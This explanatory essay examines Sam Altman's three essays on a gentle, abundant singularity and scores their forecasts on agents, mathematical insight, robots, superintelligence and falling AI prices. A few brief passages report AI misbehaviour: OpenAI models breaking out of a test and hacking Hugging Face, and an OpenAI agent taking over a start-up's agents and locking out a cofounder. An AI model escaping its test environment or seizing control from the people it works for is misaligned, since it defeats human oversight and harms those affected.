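# Sam Altman's essays on a gentle, abundant singularity

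## What are the three essays, and what do they say?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He published three essays on his personal website about how he expects advanced artificial intelligence to arrive: *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024), *Three Observations* (9 February 2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025). Together they total a little over 4,000 words. In them he predicts that intelligence will become very cheap, that material abundance will follow, and that people will adapt without upheaval.

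OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, Altman recalls that its founders had no idea they would have to build a product company or raise so much capital. That changed with ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and had more than 300 million weekly users by the time of the post. Altman also describes how OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and took him back within days. He calls the episode a failure of governance for which he was partly responsible.

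Altman calls AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a weakly defined term and uses it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes. A singularity is a period in which AI drives technological change so fast that the future becomes hard to foresee. Some journalists use the word more narrowly, as in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), where it means the threshold at which AI can improve itself.

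### *The Intelligence Age*

Altman published this essay of roughly 1,100 words on a Monday, at its own web address. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* called it a rare note from him. OpenAI was closing a large investment round at the time, and the general debate of the United Nations General Assembly opened the next day.

He begins by arguing that people today can do more than their ancestors because they inherit knowledge, tools and institutions, not because their genes have changed. He likens this inheritance to scaffolding and expects AI to add to it. He predicts that everyone will eventually have a team of virtual experts, that children will have tutors in any subject and language, and that everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now. In the line that drew the headlines, he says superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days",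 though it may take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is just under 14, which gives a range of 2030 to 2038.

Altman is confident because "deep learning worked". Deep learning is the method of training large artificial neural networks on data, and Altman claims that it improved predictably as developers put in more data and computing power, or "compute". He expects the resulting systems to help build their own successors and to speed up science generally. He sees the remaining task as supplying enough chips and energy. If the world builds too little, he warns, AI will stay scarce, countries will fight wars over it, and mostly the rich will use it. He grants that there will be downsides and names one, disruption in the labour market, but he expects most jobs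 to change more slowly than most people think. He ends with the example of the lamplighter, whose trade nobody wants back and who would find today's prosperity unimaginable.

### *Three Observations*

Altman published this essay of roughly 1,300 words on the Sunday of the Super Bowl, during which OpenAI ran its first television commercial. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported the same day that the company was in talks over a $40 billion funding round. It also mentioned Stargate, OpenAI's plan with partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. Politicians were about to meet at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where OpenAI (2025) had announced an event for policymakers and economists. Weeks earlier, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had driven down technology shares.

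The core of the essay is a set of three claims about the economics of AI.

- **Scale.** The intelligence of a model is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. With *I* for intelligence and *R* for resources, *I* ≈ *k* log *R*, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same fixed amount of intelligence. Altman appeals here to scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's performance to computing power and data.
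- **Price.** The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices bring much more use. His example is the price per token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies bill: it fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. For comparison he puts Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, at a doubling every 18 months, which is about 1.6 times a year.
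- **Value.** The social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

Under the scaling claim, spending must grow exponentially for intelligence to grow linearly, which alone would worry an investor. But Altman also claims that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so it must at some point exceed the cost. He concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gives a figure for the fall in prices but no evidence for the value claim, on which his conclusion depends.

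He then imagines a software-engineering agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. It can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but it needs a lot of supervision and will not have the biggest ideas. He asks the reader to picture a million of these agents, in every field of knowledge work. He suggests that AI may spread into nearly everything, as the transistor did, with the gains going to nearly everyone. He expects daily life in 2025 to look much like 2024, but over time he expects many goods to get far cheaper, while land and luxuries may cost more.

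The closing passages concern politics. Altman writes that OpenAI releases products early and often, partly so that society and the technology can develop together. He wants to give individuals more control over AI because he thinks the other likely path is authoritarian governments using it for mass surveillance. He doubts that technology produces equality by itself and thinks the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He raises the possibility of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He says that by 2035 anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

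### *The Gentle Singularity*

Altman opens the longest of the three essays, at roughly 1,800 words, by saying that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity has passed the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He thinks the least likely part of the scientific work is done. He says agents that do real cognitive work arrived in 2025, systems that work out novel insights will likely follow in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the physical world may come in 2027. In the 2030s, he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" and people to still love their families and swim in lakes.

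The forecast rests on feedback loops. Researchers already use AI to build better AI, which Altman calls a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI does the research that produces a better one. AI revenue pays for more data centres. Robots could in time run the supply chain that makes more robots, chip factories and data centres. As machines take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of electricity. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, what an oven uses in a little over a second.

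Altman argues that these changes could be gentle because people soon take each wonder for granted, and because an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. Near the end, he proposes first solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and want, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated".

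### The argument they share

Read together, the essays make one argument with six links:

1. Scale makes AI better: more computing power and data bring predictable gains.
2. Competence gets cheap: the price of AI work of a set quality keeps falling.
3. Cheap intelligence plus cheap energy yields abundance, because ideas and the means to carry them out have been the main limits on progress.
4. Change arrives gradually, however large it looks from a distance.
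5. People adapt: they find new work and new wants, as they did after the industrial revolution.
6. People solve the safety problem and spread access widely.

Altman argues for these links in different ways. He presents scaling and falling prices as measurements, and infers abundance from them. For gradual change and adaptation, he relies mostly on historical analogy. The last link is advice about what people should do on safety and access, and he gives little reason to expect that they will follow it. His promise of abundance depends on their following it, because he makes the promise on condition of "good governance".

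| | *The Intelligence Age* | *Three Observations* | *The Gentle Singularity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Agents arriving now; "unlimited genius" for all by 2035 | Takeoff under way; abundance in the 2030s |
| Jobs | Most change slowly | New work, perhaps unlike today's jobs | Whole classes vanish; new ones appear |
| Safety | Risks to "navigate"; no mention of alignment | Some unpopular limits; a trade-off with individual empowerment | Solve alignment first |
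| Distribution | Build enough chips and energy, or AI serves the rich | Drive down cost; perhaps a compute budget | Cheap, widespread, not too concentrated |
| Government | No stated role | Public policy matters; early intervention may be necessary; surveillance is the danger | Society sets "broad bounds"; a new social contract forms bit by bit |

Altman's tone becomes more certain over nine months. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be thousands of days away. In January 2025 he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term, and by June he wrote that the takeoff had begun. These statements are compatible, since a takeoff that starts in 2025 could still need until the 2030s to reach superintelligence. His position on price changed more clearly. On the day *The Intelligence Age* appeared, he said in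 an onstage interview with Axios, quoted in *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was a nice aspiration and not a literal statement. In *The Gentle Singularity* he described it as "well within grasp". He also became blunter about jobs, and he did not make alignment a condition of the good outcome until June 2025.

Altman's position has since shifted again, in two directions. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as ABC News reported. He still described progress as a smooth exponential with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must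 remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman conceded that this was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The essays propose no such limit. *The Gentle Singularity* says only that "we are about to find out" how far beyond human intelligence AI can go.

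### Forecast or sales pitch?

The three essays were published as personal blog posts, with no references and almost no data. *Three Observations* is the least personal. Altman opens it with OpenAI's mission, writes as "we", and thanks his colleagues Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry for reviewing drafts. In a footnote, he says that his use of "AGI" does not affect the definitions in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, thought it read rather like an official company post.

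Several commentators read the essays as attempts to persuade. Axios called *The Intelligence Age* a manifesto and noted that Altman had plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could be, because OpenAI was raising about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. Nine days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) that it had raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. O'Brien (2024), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*, reported the round as part of a shift away from the company's nonprofit roots. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, thought the United Nations meeting was the more likely occasion for the essay. He read the passage on chips and energy as a self-serving appeal to governments, though he agreed with much of what Altman wrote about jobs. The Decoder, in *"Unlimited genius" for all*,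 wrote that *Three Observations* could pass for "a soothing pill for investors" after the DeepSeek shock.

James Pethokoukis argues in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that *The Gentle Singularity* addressed a different audience. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, had just warned of 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. Pethokoukis read the essay as both a serious attempt to inform and a counternarrative that makes radical change feel inevitable and digestible so that people stop resisting it.

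Most of this evidence is circumstantial. Heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* noted that Altman gave no reason for the timing of *The Intelligence Age*, and Siegler listed half a dozen possible motives before settling on one. OpenAI raises money and launches products so often that almost any date will be close to a funding round or a launch.

There is a fair case that Altman means what he writes. McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, saw conviction in what others took for hype, and the record gives him some support. Even a hostile article, Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, quotes Altman saying in 2016 that a merger of people and machines had already begun, years before ChatGPT or these funding rounds. In blog posts from 2022, he wrote that good ideas would become the limit on what people can do, that AI would make some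 jobs "not very relevant", and that very cheap energy would transform the world. (The remark about energy came in a recruiting post for Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested.) The forecast is also made outside OpenAI. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the early stages of the singularity had begun (*Import AI 477*, 2026). Clark's employer profits from the same belief, so his agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is true, but it does count against the idea that Altman made the story up for his own investors.

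What Altman leaves out suggests that he is promoting AI as well as writing sincerely about it. In a 2023 post on AGI he wrote of "successfully navigating massive risks", and the economist Kaushik Basu singled out this candour for praise in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society*. Axios complained that a year and a half later, in *The Intelligence Age*, Altman did not address the fear that a superintelligent system could turn on its makers. His stake in AI does not make him wrong, and he attached years to his claims, a risk that a pure publicist would have avoided. Pethokoukis quotes Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes on AI, calling the predictions of Altman and Amodei "very bold, very testable".

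## How have the essays' dated predictions fared?

Five predictions in the essays are dated and specific enough to check. By December 2026, three had come true and the other two were not yet due. Altman did not say how to test them, so the tests in the table are based on the ordinary meaning of his words.

| Prediction | Altman's hedge | What would count as success | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
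| Daily life in 2025 is much like 2024 | "mostly" | Most people spend their days as before | Came true |
| Agents do "real cognitive work" in 2025 | None; he wrote it as a fact | Agents finish skilled tasks that would take a person hours | Came true, chiefly in software |
| Systems find "novel insights" in 2026 | "will likely" | AI supplies the main ideas for a new result, and outsiders confirm it | Came true in mathematics |
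| Robots do "tasks in the real world" in 2027 | "may" | Robots do varied paid work for months with nobody steering them | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence "in a few thousand days" from September 2024 | "It is possible"; it may take longer | AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | Not yet due |

Altman commits himself less the further ahead he looks. His prediction that useful robots "may" arrive in 2027 can hardly fail, because it allows for their not arriving. He also gives no probabilities that could be scored against what happens.

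The forecast about daily life was the safest of the five. Four months after making it, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that most people were still not talking to AI all day.

### Agents that do real cognitive work (2025)

Altman wrote in June 2025 that such agents had already arrived, so he was describing the present. *Three Observations* makes a bolder forecast, that a supervised software agent would "eventually" handle two-day tasks, but it gives no date. The best evidence for when such an agent appeared comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

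METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In METR's original method the curve has this form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β measures how sharply that chance drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. People often misread the time horizon as how long an AI can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, but it will fail half of such tasks.

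*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI models complete about half the time. The estimate was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even so, by the end of 2025 the best agents could complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person four or five hours. That is real cognitive work by any ordinary standard, but well short of a couple of working days, or about 16 hours.

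Agents crossed that line in 2026, but METR could not say exactly when. In May it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements beyond that were unreliable with the tasks it had. If a model passes nearly every task, the tester can tell only that the model's horizon is longer than the longest tasks.

On 20 November, METR published a revised measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work that bears on AI research. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra,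 OpenAI's flagship model, now finishes tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are partly estimates, since few people will take a test that lasts weeks. But they are well beyond what Altman's imagined agent could do, less than two years after he described it.

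He was also right that the agent would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is the limits of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Developers can apply it easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much less easily to a choice such as which research question to pursue.

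Supervision remains necessary too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR their research advances mainly with AI help, not through fully autonomous contributions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a weekly AI newsletter as thezvi, relays a start-up's account that an OpenAI agent took over the start-up's internal group of agents and locked a cofounder out of his main way to control them.

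The most serious challenge to METR's numbers comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests that a machine can mark favour tidy tasks over messy real work. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google that imply far shorter horizons. At an 80 percent success rate, he writes, the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

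Naam's data cover only a few months and include little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. As models improve, staff may also give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate. But his objection still limits what METR's horizons can establish, because nobody has shown that the two-day agent exists for office work in general, only for work that a computer can grade.

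Altman's remark that writing code "will never be the same" has held up. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview from October 2026, he described an outage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The interviewer joked that everyone at the company had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman replied, but he said the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they could not code.

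### Systems that find novel insights (2026)

Mathematics is the clearest test of this prediction, because mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof. They write it in Lean, a programming language in which every definition and step is code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons to trust this check even when an AI found the proof. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel also follows fixed logical rules, unlike the statistical AI model that found the proof.

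Lean's kernel would accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that somebody must still read the formal statement and decide whether it captures the question mathematicians care about.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced a run of results in the second half of 2026, and the checking behind them varies a great deal.

- **August: ten results.** OpenAI published 249 pages of results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, noze reports. Each came with a Lean certificate that anyone can rerun. OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten at about $2,000.
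- **September: Navier–Stokes.** These equations describe how fluids move, and a question about their solutions is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. An OpenAI model produced its solution in under four days, according to HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster voiced doubts about the project and noted similarities to his own work. Drawing on BBC News, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* says that people have not verified the solution with the same confidence as the later Riemann proof.
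- **October: hundreds of problems at once.** OpenAI said it had solved 377 problems, HotNews.ro reports. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported that many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.
- **November: the Riemann hypothesis.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. It has had the most outside checking of the four.

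Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Some of the zeros are the negative even numbers. Riemann proposed that all the others are complex numbers with real part 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how much the distribution of primes can differ from what is expected.

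Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the library's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This check guards against proving the wrong theorem. Several proof checkers then validated the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code.

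Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it a day later and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results from his own checks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the news, which came in the week of its stock market flotation, but Rubinstein, Sutherland and the two Lean organisations do not work for the company.

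Sceptics can still ask whose insight it was. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So a person chose the problem and the direction, and Claude found much of the argument. This fits Altman's prediction of systems that can "figure out novel insights", because he did not say that they would choose their own questions.

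It is less clear whether the proof amounts to an insight yet, because nobody fully understands it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, told reporters that he was "super excited" but also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Rubinstein is writing an account for human readers with help from several AI models, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require a proof to be correct and to have gained broad acceptance through understanding.

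An attempt at the same problem without AI shows how much formal checking matters. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a competing proof by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI soon found possible flaws in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*. Masullo wrote his proof as an ordinary paper, so specialists must check it by hand over months.

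Altman's prediction for 2026 therefore came true, and "will likely" now looks cautious. But it came true in mathematics, the field that suits AI best, where a model can use a Lean checker to find out within hours whether a proof works. A biologist has to run an experiment, and a researcher who picks a poor question may not find out for years. METR found that models could not design a useful test of AI, which is a reason not to treat the mathematical results as evidence about science in general.

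### Robots that do real-world tasks (2027)

In this prediction, Altman must mean robots that can do varied work in places that nobody has set up for them. Industrial arms have welded car bodies for decades, so the prediction, taken literally, came true long before he made it.

Paid work is better evidence than a company's video of a robot folding laundry. The company chooses the task, the room and the take, and a person may be operating the robot from elsewhere. A paying customer has decided that the robot is worth its cost, but a worker may still stand beside it to correct mistakes. Altman expects robots to build more robots, which would require them to work without remote operators or workers standing by. If each robot needed a minder, the number of available minders would limit the growth.

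The dated prediction would come true if a handful of robots stocked shelves unaided in 2027. That would be little evidence that robots can run a supply chain, which Altman describes as not "that far off" without giving a date. In the October 2026 interview, he still talked about robots helping to build data centres in the future.

### Superintelligence in "a few thousand days"

A count from 23 September 2024 reaches 1,000 days on 20 June 2027, 2,000 on 16 March 2030, and 3,000 on 10 December 2032. About 800 days had passed by the start of December 2026. Since "a few" normally means at least two or three, nobody can fairly call the prediction late before the 2030s. Altman could defend it even then, because he said only that the date was possible.

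Other forecasters have been bolder. The scenario *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, placed superintelligence in late 2027. In November 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it could come "as early as 2026", according to notes on AI predictions kept by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood. The year 2026 is almost over, and no system meets the definition.

Some observers shortened their forecasts in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR was much less sure. Its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times,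 and although it saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, it said it had no confidence in that conclusion, Infobae reports.

Naam draws the opposite lesson from the slow growth he sees in real work, and thinks the charts behind the short forecasts are badly misleading. The disagreement depends on whether skill at tasks a computer can check carries over to tasks that need judgment. If it does, superintelligence by 2030 is a reasonable extrapolation from the horizons. Otherwise, AI could keep proving famous theorems for years and still need people to decide what is worth doing. The evidence so far allows for either outcome. It makes Altman's range look less fanciful than it did in 2024, but gives no good reason to prefer either end.

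People may also disagree about whether the date has arrived. Claude outperformed a professional mathematician on the most famous problem in his field, in the same month that METR's staff found no use for any AI test that a model had designed. Whether such a system counts as superintelligent depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all intellectual work". Altman has already backed away from the related term AGI. Lockwood records him calling it "not a super-useful term" in 2025, months after he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

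### Claims too vague to score

Altman gives dates for his largest promises but no way to measure them. In *Three Observations* he suggests that within a decade everyone on Earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person alive in 2025. He does not say who that person is or how to measure impact. Some kinds of impact are also relative. A president or the founder of a large company has impact partly because other people do not hold the same position, and AI cannot give that position to everyone.

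Altman predicted that by 2035 anyone will be able to command as much intellect as everyone alive in 2025 combined. One could try to score this by counting agents, one for each of some eight billion people. But the agent he imagines lacks the biggest new ideas, and eight billion copies of it might lack them too. The prediction can't be scored this way without a rule for weighing the number of agents against their quality.

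The claim for 2030 is easier to define. Altman expects that one person will be able to get strikingly more done than in 2020, and some anecdotes already support him. thezvi mentions Eli Tyre, who spent 70 hours at the screen over two months building software with a Claude subscription. An Anthropic model estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. That is a hundredfold gain, but it is a model's estimate for one enthusiast, and writing software is what these systems do best. A proper test would compare what ordinary workers in many kinds of jobs finish in 2030 with what such workers finished in 2020.

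Altman's predictions for the years after 2030 allow for both continuity and radical change. He writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", and in the next paragraph that in other very important ways they "are likely going to be wildly different". Both statements will be true if people in 2036 still swim in lakes and also live among robots, and the first will hold even if the robots never come.

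## Will intelligence become as cheap as the essays say?

Altman forecasts that anyone in 2035 will command as much intellect as everyone alive in 2025, which is a forecast about price. He also expects investment in AI to keep growing, and that depends on price too, because investors will keep investing only if AI earns more than it costs. He bases both predictions on the claims about scale, price and value in *Three Observations*. Writing the claims about scale and value as equations shows what must be true for the investment to be profitable.

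### When exponential spending pays

Leaving out constants, the scaling claim is that intelligence equals the natural logarithm of resources, or *I* = ln *R*. Each additional unit of intelligence multiplies the resources needed by *e*, about 2.7, so ten more units multiply them by about 22,000.

Now suppose that the value *V* of a model grows exponentially with its intelligence, at a rate *k*:

*V* = e^(*kI*) = e^(*k* ln *R*) = *R*^*k*

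The exponential cancels the logarithm, so value grows as resources raised to the power *k*. If a company spends ten times as much, value rises about threefold when *k* is 0.5, tenfold when *k* is 1, and about 32-fold when *k* is 1.5. When *k* is below 1, each extra dollar earns less than the one before, and investors should stop when the last dollar only breaks even. Returns per extra dollar rise when *k* is above 1, so investors should continue until they run out of chips, power or money.

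Altman claims more than a *k* above 1. He calls the growth in value "super-exponential", which means faster than e^(*kI*) for any fixed *k*. One such curve is *V* = e^(*I*²), which equals *R*^(ln *R*), so the exponent rises with spending. The claim doesn't establish when such value overtakes cost, and an investor could run out of money before it does.

A weaker premise can also support his conclusion, though he does not argue this way. Suppose each dollar buys more AI every year because chips and software improve. Let *A* be that efficiency, *S* the spending, and (*AS*)^*k* the resulting value. With *k* below 1, the most profitable level of spending is proportional to *A*^(*k*/(1−*k*)). If *k* is 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency justifies tenfold more spending; if *k* is one third, it justifies about threefold more. So investment can grow exponentially for years despite diminishing returns,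 provided efficiency also grows exponentially. Altman's case therefore depends more on the price trend than on the claim about value.

There is little direct evidence on *k*. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, a summary of an interview, reports that OpenAI's finance chief endorsed a rule of thumb that one gigawatt of computing brings in about $10 billion of revenue a year. If that held at every scale, revenue would be proportional to resources and *k* would be 1, the borderline case. But the rule describes selling more of the same product while customers are waiting for it, whereas Altman's claim is about the extra value of a smarter product. According to the same summary, a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, or five years of that revenue before any running costs.

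*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how much more buyers pay for a better model, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from public test scores. In the earliest 13-month window, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much per token. In the latest window, it cost only about 1.9 times as much. This decline seems to count against Altman, but it depends on which tests are included. When Zhu left out six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the premium rose instead, from about 1.3 to 1.6 times. Prices are also a poor guide to value where sellers compete hard, because buyers keep much of the benefit.

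This gap between value and revenue is a problem for the whole argument. The "socioeconomic" value Altman writes about goes to everyone, but the investors who pay for data centres need revenue, so AI could be worth a great deal to the world and still be a poor investment.

### The 150-fold example

Altman's example of a 150-fold drop in price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 does not match OpenAI's list prices. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* lists GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 at $5 and $15, a sixfold drop for input and a fourfold drop for output. A price cut that August increased the total drops to twelvefold for input and sixfold for output.

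The figure does fit GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. These prices were 200 and 100 times lower than GPT-4's, and the midpoint is 150. Altman may have meant this model, or the word "mini" may have been lost when a colleague supplied the number.

The correction does not refute his point. GPT-4o mini scored a little below the original GPT-4 on a standard test of general knowledge, so it is a reasonable, if slightly generous, stand-in for "a given level of AI". GPT-4o was better than GPT-4, so the cost of GPT-4's abilities had fallen further than GPT-4o's price suggests. But neither model gives Altman's rate of tenfold a year. Assuming three input tokens for every output token, the fall is about fourfold a year using GPT-4o and about fortyfold using GPT-4o mini, so the estimate depends heavily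 on which two models are compared.

### How fast prices have fallen

The venture capital firm a16z published the tenfold figure in November 2024, before Altman used it. The firm warned that the decline might slow because some of the savings behind it, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, may be hard to repeat. Since then, several groups have measured the trend with much more data.

The best support for Altman comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report written with Luke Emberson, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026) gives an example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent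 on GPQA Diamond, an exam in doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the pace of AI's price decline at four times that of DNA sequencing and 18 times that of lithium batteries. These comparisons are rougher than they look, because the series for computing stops in 2001, the one for electricity stops in 1973, and Epoch extrapolated the AI trend for the years before 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's*).

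Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) got lower figures in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the token price at the time. This accounts for the long written reasoning of recent models, which can make an answer expensive even when each token is cheap. They then estimated how the cost of achieving a fixed score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier rival had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and nearly twelvefold a year on a mathematics test. On a software repair test, they had too few models to rule out no fall at all. This gap in the data matters because agents do most of their paid work in software.

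Zhu's estimate is far lower still. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of 1.7. The central figures range from 29 to 59 percent, depending on how one measures capability. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that did more at about the same price as the old ones, rather than from companies cutting the price of existing models. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and the price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

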